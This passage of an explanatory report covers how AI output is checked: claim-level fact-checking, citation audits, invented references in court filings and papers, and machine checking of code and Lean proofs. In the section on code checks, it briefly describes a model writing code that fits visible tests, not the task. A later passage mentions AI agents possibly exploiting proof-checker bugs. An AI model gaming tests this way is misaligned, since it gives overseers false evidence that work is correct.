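The *LLMpedia* judge is instructed to label a claim "insufficient", never "refuted", if the evidence doesn't mention it. This prevents unfounded refutations, but it also keeps the false rate low when a model invents things, because few web pages contradict an invented claim, such as that somebody won a prize that doesn't exist.

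Saeed and Razniewski also point out that 68.4% is more than 21 points below the model's score on MMLU, but this gap depends on how undecided claims are counted. Precision, which ignores those claims, was 97.1%, higher than leading models' MMLU scores of around 90%. The two tests also differ in format. Each MMLU question has four possible answers, one of which is known to be right, so a model that guesses gets about a quarter of the questions right. In the audit, the model chose what to claim, and a true claim counted against it if Wikipedia's article left the fact out.

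The check on GPT-4.1-nano's labels was also small. For the Wikipedia evidence, one person reviewed 33 labels of each kind and agreed with 29 "supported", 27 "refuted" and 31 "insufficient". Saeed and Razniewski argue that the disagreements largely cancel out, because the reviewer assigned the three labels 37, 24 and 38 times. At least one of these figures is wrong, since a reviewer who agreed with 27 "refuted" labels must have assigned that label at least 27 times.

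The errors also cancel less well in the random sample than in this balanced set, because supported claims outnumber undecided ones by more than two to one, so mistaken "supported" labels matter more. At the same error rates, the reviewer would have found support for at most about 62% of the claims, not 68.4%. If one of the four disputed "supported" labels belonged to a refuted claim, the estimated false rate would rise from 1.2% to about 3%. These estimates are rough because 33 labels of each kind are too few to measure error rates precisely.

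A stronger judge may do better. In a related task in *FineVerify* (2026), human reviewers agreed with 114 of 118 labels from GPT-5-mini.

### When splitting changes the claim

A program might shorten the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" to "France has a population of 64.5 million". A source that includes the overseas departments would then seem to refute the claim. If the program keeps the sentence whole, one wrong detail makes the entire claim unsupported.

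*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps the core claim and attaches each detail as a separate part. If a sentence has three parts and only the year is wrong, it gets two points out of three. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore. The improvement is small, but TriQua also shows which detail is wrong.

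The number of claims affects the score too, as *DecMetrics* (2025) points out. An answer with one true statement and one false one scores 50%, but if the program splits the true statement into three overlapping claims, the score rises to 75%. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split a sentence about Longwood House in this way, into separate claims that the house was a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world.

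Splitting an answer too little can also hide errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes multi-part statements that passed even though the evidence supported only some of their parts.

The model that splits the answer into claims may also correct it without being asked. If an answer gives Boston as Feynman's birthplace and the splitting model writes "Feynman was born in Queens", the checker will find support for the claim and the error won't appear in the results. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes this failure but doesn't measure its effect on scores. Some developers try to prevent it by instructing the model to copy factual errors unchanged, as in *FactReasoner* (2025).

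Such changes seem to be rare in ordinary texts. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers compared 410 claims with the 15 answers they came from. One misstated its answer, and another 13 were accurate but unclear without their context. Fifteen answers are too few to show how often splitting fails on difficult material. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

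### When the evidence is missing, misread or out of date

A checker can fail to find the right evidence, or find it and misread it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) separates these failures using 293 claims with known labels. The researchers first gave a small model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, access only to evidence that human annotators had selected. They then had it search full collections, including 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia.

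| Test set | Accuracy with selected evidence | Accuracy with full collection |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (claims based on Wikipedia) | 81.0% | 62.0% |
| FEVER 2.0 (harder claims of the same kind) | 74.2% | 57.0% |
| AVeriTeC (real-world claims) | 65.0% | 36.0% |

For the Wikipedia claims, nearly all of the loss came from claims that should have been labelled "not enough information". The model labelled 49 of these 65 claims correctly with the selected evidence, but only 14 with the full collection. The selected evidence for many of them contained nothing on the subject. Once the model could find related passages, it usually labelled the claim as supported or refuted. If other judges do the same, audits will underestimate how many claims are unverifiable.

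The model also made the opposite mistake. With the selected evidence, it failed to reach a verdict on 34 claims that had one, and for 33 of them it had all the evidence it needed. One false claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. In its written reasoning, the model correctly concluded that the evidence refuted this, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. One of the rules detected the mismatch but could only withdraw the verdict, not correct it. A different rule, meant for claims about what somebody had said, was triggered by "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb.

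Pavlíček and colleagues tried several methods that let the model ask follow-up questions or plan its own searches, but none clearly recovered the lost accuracy. The checker's verdicts also varied between runs. When the team repeated 293 requests exactly, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, 20 verdicts changed.

Claims in research reports are even harder to check, because the evidence may be spread across several papers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 621 claims from reports written by AI research agents. SAFE labelled 55.9% of them correctly and VeriScore 52.5%. According to the paper, about 59% of the claims were supported, so a checker that labelled every claim "supported" would have done better than either.

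Huang and colleagues' own agent, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, summarises entire documents and asks follow-up questions about details. It was right on 83.4% of the claims with GPT-4.1, at $1.16 per claim, and on 87.2% with GPT-5. The test may favour it somewhat, because experts had revised the answer key partly by reviewing its earlier verdicts. Those reviews were needed because experts working alone were right on only 60.8% of a set of hidden control claims. They reached 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing agents' verdicts and evidence.

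Evidence can also change between the answer and the check. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) excluded at least 248 claims from 25 of Google's AI-written search summaries because they concerned things like the weather or school closures. A page that supported such a claim in the morning could contradict it by the afternoon. For older claims, later pages may contain information nobody had at the time, so *OpenFC* (2026), a fact-checking agent, ignores pages published after a set date. It also ignores pages without a clear date, so it loses some good sources.

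Pages that agree may have copied from one another, so their agreement may add little evidence, as with Wikipedia and OpenSanctions on Feynman's birthplace. Saeed and Razniewski exclude Wikipedia and its copies when they search other websites, but their search could still return an article by a journalist who looked up the birthplace on Wikipedia.

### True claims that mislead together

An answer can mislead even if every claim in it is true. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of Amy, who leaves her violent partner, Mike, and later goes out with John one evening. If a summary puts the evening with John first, that evening seems to have caused the violence, although both events happened.

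The researchers built a test from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, with versions that put the events in a misleading order. FActScore's AUC for distinguishing accurate summaries from misleading ones was 0.50, no better than guessing, as expected for a method that checks each fact separately when both versions contain the same facts. GPT-4o-mini did somewhat better when it judged the whole text at once, with an AUC of 0.64. The team's method, which also checks the order of events, improved on the existing claim-by-claim methods by more than 8 points.

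Leaving out a warning can mislead a reader as much as a false claim can. "Diclofenac relieves pain" is true, but a patient taking apixaban also needs to know that combining the two drugs raises the risk of bleeding. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), groups of models discussed sets of facts, and the result was more likely to mislead when fewer of the facts remained after the discussion. The correlation was weak, at about −0.3 for news articles, partly because it also matters which facts are lost. Losing a caveat or counterevidence can mislead readers even if many other facts remain.

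### Measuring what an answer leaves out

None of the four rates counts omissions. An answer that gives only Feynman's birth year can have a true rate of 100%. SAFE and VeriScore therefore also measure recall, which is how much of the expected information the answer contains:

R = min(s / K, 1)

Here K is the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain. They then combine recall with the true rate, P, in a single score:

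F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If all four claims in a short answer are supported but K, the number of supported claims needed for full recall, is 16, then precision is 1, recall is 0.25 and F1 is 0.4.

The score depends heavily on K, and no value of K is obviously right. In the SAFE results quoted in *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers, so a model's score can change when other models are added to the comparison. The formula also counts every supported claim equally, so an answer could reach K with trivial claims and still omit the Nobel Prize.

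In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) instead list reference facts from retrieved documents. A language model rates each fact's relevance and importance, and an answer's recall is the share of the facts it contains, weighted by these ratings. Suppose the list for Feynman has two facts, his Nobel Prize with a weight of 1 and his bongo playing with a weight of 0.25. An answer that mentions only the prize has a recall of 1 / 1.25 = 80%, and one that mentions only the bongo playing has a recall of 20%.

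This is a better definition of completeness, but it depends on good documents. In Jafari and colleagues' test of biographies, only 14.1% of the claims in the best model's answers were supported, far below the 58.3% that human checkers found for ChatGPT in 2023. The models were small or old by 2026 standards, but that probably doesn't explain so large a difference. The reference lists averaged 11.4 facts per person, which suggests that the retrieved documents contained little. A detailed biography checked against those documents could be entirely true and still get a low score.

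## Checking the sources an answer cites

Looking for independent evidence on every claim takes a long time, so many readers check only the sources that an answer cites. This can confirm that a source makes the claim, but not that the claim is true. Many citations also don't support the claims they are attached to.

### Five checks in order of cost

1. *Does the source exist?* Software can look up its title or identifier in a catalogue. For scientific papers, the identifier is usually a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the paper's web page.
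2. *Do its details match?* Software can compare the authors, title, year and journal with the catalogue's record. A person may have to decide whether a mismatch is a typing error or an invention.
3. *Does a quoted passage appear in it?* Software can search for the words if it has the full text.
4. *Does it support the claim?* Somebody has to read the relevant passage and judge whether it states or implies the claim.
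5. *Is it a good source?* This takes knowledge of the subject, although lists of unreliable or outdated sources can help.

If a citation fails an early check, there is no need to run the later ones, but passing the early checks is little evidence that it will pass the rest. For example, "Feynman was born in Queens", cited to the Nobel facts page, passes the first two checks and fails the fourth.

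*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) similarly matches checks to mistakes for US law. Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, a non-profit whose software compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection and flags any it can't find. Somebody still has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the point. A later court may also have overturned the case. Lawyers check this with a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions have treated each case, so software can do part of the fifth check in law.

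Journalism has no equivalent of a citator. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Euronews, July 2026) reported on chatbots that used a sanctioned outlet as a source. Such a citation can pass the first four checks, because the cited article exists and contains the claim.

The third and fourth checks are easy to confuse. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that quotations in his brief did not exist, although the cases he had cited were real. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases, and in November 2026 the court ordered him to pay $2,500.

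### How well software finds invented references

Even the first two checks are harder to automate than they seem. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems with 33, such as wrong authors, incorrect DOIs or sources they could not verify.

| Tool | Problem references found, of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
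|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

False alarms matter more in ordinary papers, where few references are invented. If 3 references in 1,000 were invented and RefChecker performed as it did in this test, it would probably find all 3, but it would also flag about 500 sound ones. The test covered three documents, too few to predict the false-alarm rate elsewhere. Many of the errors came from misreading PDF files or from gaps in the databases. Badalova and Mayr recommend checking every flagged reference by hand.

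Software can also miss invented references because it fails to extract them from the text. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) rechecked 50 survey papers about AI and found 13 probable fabrications in 4 of them. An earlier version of the audit had extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, including 3 of the 4 with probable fabrications. An audit that reports no invented references should therefore also report how many references it extracted.

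### Real sources that don't contain the claim

Wiki Education trains students and other newcomers to edit Wikipedia. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, it describes using Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, to check 3,078 new articles created in its programmes since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, none from before ChatGPT's launch. About half of Wiki Education's staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the flagged articles.

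Only 7% of the flagged articles had invented sources, the problem the staff had expected to find. More than two-thirds failed verification, which on Wikipedia means the cited source doesn't contain the information. The sources were real and looked relevant, so somebody had to read them to discover the problem. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

Wiki Education didn't report a matched check of human-written articles by similar newcomers. That comparison matters because people also cite sources badly. In medical papers, for example, the error rate for quotations is 16.9%. If each citation in an article with 20 citations had that chance of failing, independently of the others, the article would have a 98% chance of containing at least one failure. Wiki Education doesn't state how many citations had to fail for an article to count as failing, so the two-thirds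 figure alone can't show that AI-written articles are worse. The finding that nearly every cited sentence failed in most of the AI-written articles is much stronger evidence, since that failure rate is far above the rate in medical papers.

The results also apply only to articles that Pangram flagged. False alarms on ordinary prose seem rare, because Pangram classified all the student edits from 2015 up to ChatGPT's launch as human. But it may have missed articles whose authors rewrote the model's text, and some of those authors may also have checked the sources.

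Wiki Education's July 2026 update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, explains that staff use Pangram only to choose which text to check. They remove flagged text from live articles and ask the person who added it to confirm each claim by quoting the paragraph it came from. If the person can, the text may return. The quotations make review easier because software can confirm that each quoted paragraph exists, and the reviewer has to read only that paragraph.

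The share of students' contributions that Pangram flagged as AI-written peaked in the spring of 2025, then fell to just above 10% after Wiki Education introduced training and warnings. Wiki Education can't measure how much AI-written text Pangram misses, so some of the fall may be because students got better at disguising it.

### English Wikipedia's 2026 guideline

On 20 March 2026, volunteer editors of English Wikipedia accepted a rule against using language models to generate or rewrite articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and that support was overwhelming. The previous guideline had banned only new articles generated from scratch.

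Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated content has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to translate articles from other languages' Wikipedias and to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing. A person has to review the copyedits, and the model may not add content. Even a copyedit can make a correct citation wrong without changing the footnote. The guideline, quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), warns that a model can go beyond the request and change a sentence's meaning so that the cited sources no longer support it.

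Wikipedia editors can't always recognise a model's text, and some people write in a similar style. According to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, editors should therefore judge whether the text follows Wikipedia's main content policies rather than rely on style alone, as the site's guideline instructs. One of these policies is *Verifiability*, so in doubtful cases an editor still has to open the sources.

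### Audits of search tools and news assistants

In early 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could find the source of a passage. Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers. They gave every tool an excerpt from each article and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The excerpts were easy to trace, since a Google search for each one returned the original article among the first three results.

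Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the AI search tools it tested answered more than 60% of queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses.

Some publishers had blocked the tools' web crawlers, so the tools could not be expected to find every article, though they could have declined to answer. The researchers ran each query only once. The test is also old by 2026 standards. It covered only the first two checks, and a tool that correctly identifies an article may still misreport its contents.

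In a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, journalists at 22 broadcasters rated more than 3,000 whole answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue and 31% had problems with sourcing. The article cited these results in July 2026, but they date from October 2025. On a smaller scale, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found in August that several chatbots repeated false claims both before and after it had published articles about them, so a chatbot won't necessarily use a good source even when one exists.

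Tools that search specialist literature invent fewer references. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers checked the citations in answers about a common operation on boys. All 47 of OpenEvidence's citations were verifiable, while 13 of DeepSeek's 39 and 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33 were fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none, but 34 of its 40 citations were general mentions of guidelines, too vague to look up. The reviewers classified the references by authenticity, and an authentic reference may still not support the answer. Legal retrieval tools also search real documents, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%.

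Research agents search for sources and cite them while writing long reports. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) concludes from earlier work that retrieval reduces invented references but doesn't eliminate them. There is less evidence on whether agents' sources support their claims. In the DeepFact test, 59% of claims were supported, but the test was designed to compare checkers, so this figure is not a reliable estimate for agents in general.

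### Invented cases in court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and opposing counsel questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. A search of any independent legal database would have shown that the cases did not exist.

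Charlotin maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a worldwide database of hallucinations in legal filings. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

The database generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material. It therefore leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that the court never mentioned in a decision. It has better coverage of the United States than of most other countries because US court records are easier to obtain. Readers can't calculate an error rate from it because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI.

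Mistakes in the entries seem to be a smaller problem. A researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society reviewed 117 entries listed as involving US lawyers and legal staff and excluded 3, two because they involved people representing themselves and one because it was a duplicate.

The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and he thinks the total is small, all things considered.

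Errors may also have become harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a US appeals court, which observed in February that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. A court clerk can discover that a case doesn't exist with one search, but has to read a real case to find out that a brief misstates it. If lawyers now confirm that the cases they cite exist but don't check what those cases say, the number of recorded incidents will fall faster than the number of bad citations.

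### Invented references in scientific papers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited the references in biomedical papers and published the results in The Lancet in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. For each reference with an identifier, software looked up the record and compared it with the reference. If they didn't match, the software searched four databases for the title and counted the reference as fabricated if none of them listed it.

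In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference, and in 2025 one in 458 did. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the rate reached one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were invented, each attributed to real urologists.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates invented references from the rise in the share of references that don't match a database. Some real references also fail to match, for example because of a misread title, but the unmatched share was fairly stable before language models came into wide use. The paper therefore uses only the increase above that level as its estimate.

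| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | about 2.5 million, biomedical | about 2.5 million, from four archives in many fields |
| References | 97.1 million | 111 million |
| Result | 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | 146,932 invented references estimated for 2025 |
| What it leaves out | 28.5 million references that it could not verify through an identifier | real titles with invented authors or other details |
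| Main uncertainty | about 9% of flagged references may be false alarms | cannot identify which references are invented |

The two results are much further apart than the difference in fields can explain. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone for PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz and colleagues used. That is twice what Topaz and colleagues found in just over three years. The references that Topaz and colleagues skipped probably explain part of the gap, since an invented reference may well have no identifier, so their count is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could also be too high if something other than invention made references harder to match.

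Neither audit proves that a model wrote any particular reference. Paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, could have invented some of the references. But Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in papers whose wording showed signs of AI use, which suggests that language models are a major cause.

Smaller audits that checked references by hand found the same trend. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspicious references in papers on computing education and confirmed that 30 of them, in 14 papers, were invented. One of these had a real title and the right conference, but every author was wrong, so a check of titles alone would have accepted it. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025.

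Peer review misses many of these references. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Once published, an invented reference can also make later checks less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it finds only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so an invented reference would pass their check if enough authors had copied it.

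All these counts of scientific references measure only whether a source exists and, in some cases, whether its details match the citation. A paper with no invented references could still misreport every source it cites.

### Forty citations from a long report

Suppose that a research agent has written a report with 400 citations. If reading a source and judging its support takes ten minutes, checking all of them would take one person more than eight working days. A sample is quicker:

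1. Run the first three checks on all 400 citations with software, and look by hand at anything it flags.
2. Number the citations and let a random-number generator choose 40. Each citation is one claim with its source, so a source that the report cites five times counts five times.
3. Open each of the 40 sources, find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim. Save the passage so that somebody else can review the decision.
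4. Count the failures and calculate a range for the whole report.

If 5 of the 40 sampled citations are unsupported, the estimated rate is 12.5%, or 50 of the report's 400 citations. The 95% confidence interval is about 5.5% to 26%, or 22 to 104 citations. This range includes the 16.9% error rate for peer-reviewed medical papers, so the sample is too small to show whether the report's rate is higher or lower.

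Correcting the 5 bad citations barely improves the report, because about 45 more probably remain among the 360 that nobody has read. Even if all 40 citations in the sample had been supported, up to about 9% of the report's citations could still be bad. A random sample is also as likely to include a trivial claim as an important one. If a hospital wanted to change a drug dose because of the report, somebody would need to read every source cited for that recommendation, including those outside the sample.

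### Links that nobody opens

*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Yet a survey described in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) found that the names of the sources affect how much people trust an answer. The BBC has warned that people are more likely to trust an answer that cites a well-known news organisation, even when the answer is wrong.

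Trusting a citation without checking it is reasonable with printed books and encyclopedias. An author usually has to find a source before citing it, and a false citation can damage the author's reputation. Other people may also have checked the citation. A model can generate a link to a source that doesn't exist. Often only one person sees the answer, so if that person doesn't open the link, nobody will.

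A link can be a sign that a reference is invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a 2023 test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which 18% of the invented references came with a link, compared with 5% of the real ones.

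## Checking calculations, code and proofs by machine

A program can fully check some kinds of answer in a fraction of a second, with the same result every time. By contrast, reading the sources for forty citations takes a person most of a working day, and two careful readers may still disagree about what a passage supports.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Suppose a user asks a model for the prime factors of 829,348,951, and it answers 7,919 and 104,729. The user can confirm the product with one multiplication on a calculator. The simplest way to find the factors is to divide the number by each prime in turn until one divides it exactly, which takes 1,000 divisions here because 7,919 is the 1,000th prime.

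If the two factors are about the same length, every two digits added to the number make this search for them about ten times as long, while multiplying them to check the answer takes barely longer. The check works the same way whether the model calculated the factors, remembered them or guessed.

Other answers about the same number are harder to check. A model's answer that 829,348,951 has no prime factor below 7,000 would be correct, but it would not include a pair of factors to multiply as a check. The obvious check is to divide the number by each of the 900 primes below 7,000, which repeats the search.

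For ordinary arithmetic, a model can write a formula and leave the calculation to a computer. If a user asks what $1,000 grows to in ten years at 5% interest, the formula 1,000 × 1.05^10 gives $1,628.89. The arithmetic is right, but if the bank adds interest monthly, the correct answer is $1,647.01. Someone still has to check the formula against the terms of the account.

### A model proposes and a program decides

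Many systems use this asymmetry in a loop:

1. The user states the task in a form that a program can check.
2. The model generates a candidate answer.
3. A deterministic program accepts or rejects it.
4. After a rejection, the model tries again, often with the error message added to its input.

If a model solves a problem once in 50 attempts, 200 independent attempts have a 98% chance of including at least one correct answer. The user sees only the answer the checker accepts, so the model's randomness affects the cost and waiting time but not the correctness of the result.

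Generating answers until a checker accepts one works only if the checker never accepts a wrong answer. If it accepts one in every 1,000 wrong answers, and the model is right once in 50 attempts, about 5% of the accepted answers would be wrong. On a harder problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts, about 91% would be wrong, because the checker would usually accept a wrong answer before the model produced a correct one.

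### Type checks, tests and proofs of code

The easiest check to run on code is a type check, which confirms that each part of a program receives and returns the right kind of data. For example, a leap-year function should take a whole number and return yes or no. Tests and formal verification can catch more errors, as the three versions of this function discussed earlier show.

| Check | Version 1: divisible by 4 | Version 2: divisible by 4 but not by 100 | Version 3: the full Gregorian rule |
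|---|---|---|---|
| Type check | passes | passes | passes |
| Tests on 2000, 2023 and 2024 | passes | fails | passes |
| Proof for every year | impossible | impossible | possible |

A model that can see the tests may write code that fits them instead of the task. For example, if a leap-year function is tested only on 2000, 2024 and one year that isn't a leap year, a function that returns yes for 2000 and 2024 and no for every other year would pass all three tests. Developers can guard against this by hiding some tests from the model.

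The people who maintain a software project may also have good reasons to reject code that works. The code may duplicate a function the project already has, or be so convoluted that nobody can safely change it later. The same problem arises with machine-checked mathematics, so Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) audited AI-written projects for reuse of existing results as well as for correctness in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*.

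Models can now write proofs about code too. De Moura's slides *Lean* (2026) describe how a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean, a programming language that can also express proofs. The converted code passed the test suite, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input.

Such a proof covers only what its specification covers, as CompCert's wrong translations showed. A researcher who looked for bugs in the converted library found none in the proven code but two outside it. One allowed a denial-of-service attack through behaviour that nobody had specified. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need once compiled.

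If a model also writes the specification, the specification may be wrong too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, a 2026 audit of verified code generation, describes one possible source of error in Lean, whose natural numbers start at 0. Subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. A specification that used these numbers for a bank balance would treat an overdraft as a balance of zero.

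One way to check a generated specification is to prove it equivalent to a reference specification. The audit found that this can miss defects, some of which appeared only when Claude tried to prove programs correct. Some task descriptions are also ambiguous. One required dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but didn't specify whether a single-digit month was acceptable, and a proof can't determine which reading the user intended.

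### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing proofs that a computer can check. A person or a model writes a formal statement and a proof of it. Lean's kernel, the program at its core, then checks that every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. Subramanian's *Lecture 14* (2026) describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The proof can come from any source because the kernel examines only the proof.

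A proof checker such as Lean can check proofs that are too long for anyone to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Checking it takes a powerful computer. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician whom Anthropic asked to look at the proof describes running out of memory before the check succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

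The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted the invalid proof. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the kernel had skipped a check, and Lean's developers issued a fix within an hour of the bug report. A week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, had also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug.

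In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) used the case to question the value of second checkers. He knew of none that had caught an error missed by a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used an AI to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is evidence that a second checker helps, although the mistakes were found through a deliberate search and not in a proof that anyone had relied on.

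Lean's developers have since added con-leche, a kernel with its own machine-checked proof of consistency. The proof rules out programming mistakes in that kernel, but it assumes that set theory is consistent, and the compiler could still introduce an error (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). A version in another language, Rust, reduces the risk from the compiler, since the two compilers are unlikely to share a bug.

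According to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and mathematicians checked it with the new kernel, con-leche. Breitner, who created con-leche, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

### What Lean covers in the matrix multiplication result

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The standard method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^3 operations, but faster methods exist. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that such methods can approach. In November 2026 OpenAI published a proof that this exponent is exactly 2.25, with the exponent formalized in Lean. For very large matrices, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8 with the best possible methods, compared with 8 for the standard one.

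*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) compares a paper with its Lean version. The paper's main theorem allows division, while the Lean statement allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

| Result | Formalized in Lean | Re-proved by people |
|---|---|---|
| The exponent is at most 9/4 | yes | yes |
| The exponent is at least 9/4 | yes, without division | none reported by 30 November |
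| For every n of at least 2, the task needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions | no | none reported by 30 November |

Leaving out division makes little difference to the exponent. Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that divisions can be removed without changing it over infinite fields (number systems such as the real numbers). But the exact bound in the last row goes beyond what Lean checked.

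The upper bound has the most human support. OpenAI's first proof of it, in October, covered only the complex numbers. According to Maier, Rafael Pass then proved it independently, and Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam showed that it holds over all fields. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (Shpilka, 2026) also presents an explicit algorithm. The Lean proof is the main evidence for the lower bound.

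Anyone with a suitable computer can rerun that check. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the site rebuilt the Lean proof from source and that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted it. The formal statement is short, so a mathematician who knows Lean can read it without reading the proof.

### What Lean covers in the lattice results

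Lattices are regular arrangements of points, and problems about them are the basis of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. In November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattices with Lean formalizations. The main result is a quantum attack on certain structured lattices, whose regular algebra makes encryption faster. Other results support the security of unstructured lattices.

Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a blog post, warns that the formal correctness of the Lean proofs does not show that their theorems match every claim in the papers, and links to a file called "departures" in Anthropic's repository. Anyone relying on a particular claim has to compare it with the Lean statement.

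Even an exact match wouldn't show whether encryption in use is at risk. The attack's advantage appears as n, the size of each structured part of the lattice, becomes extremely large. Ryan (2026) writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that current standards set n to 256, 512 or 1,024, which is far too small for the advantage to appear.

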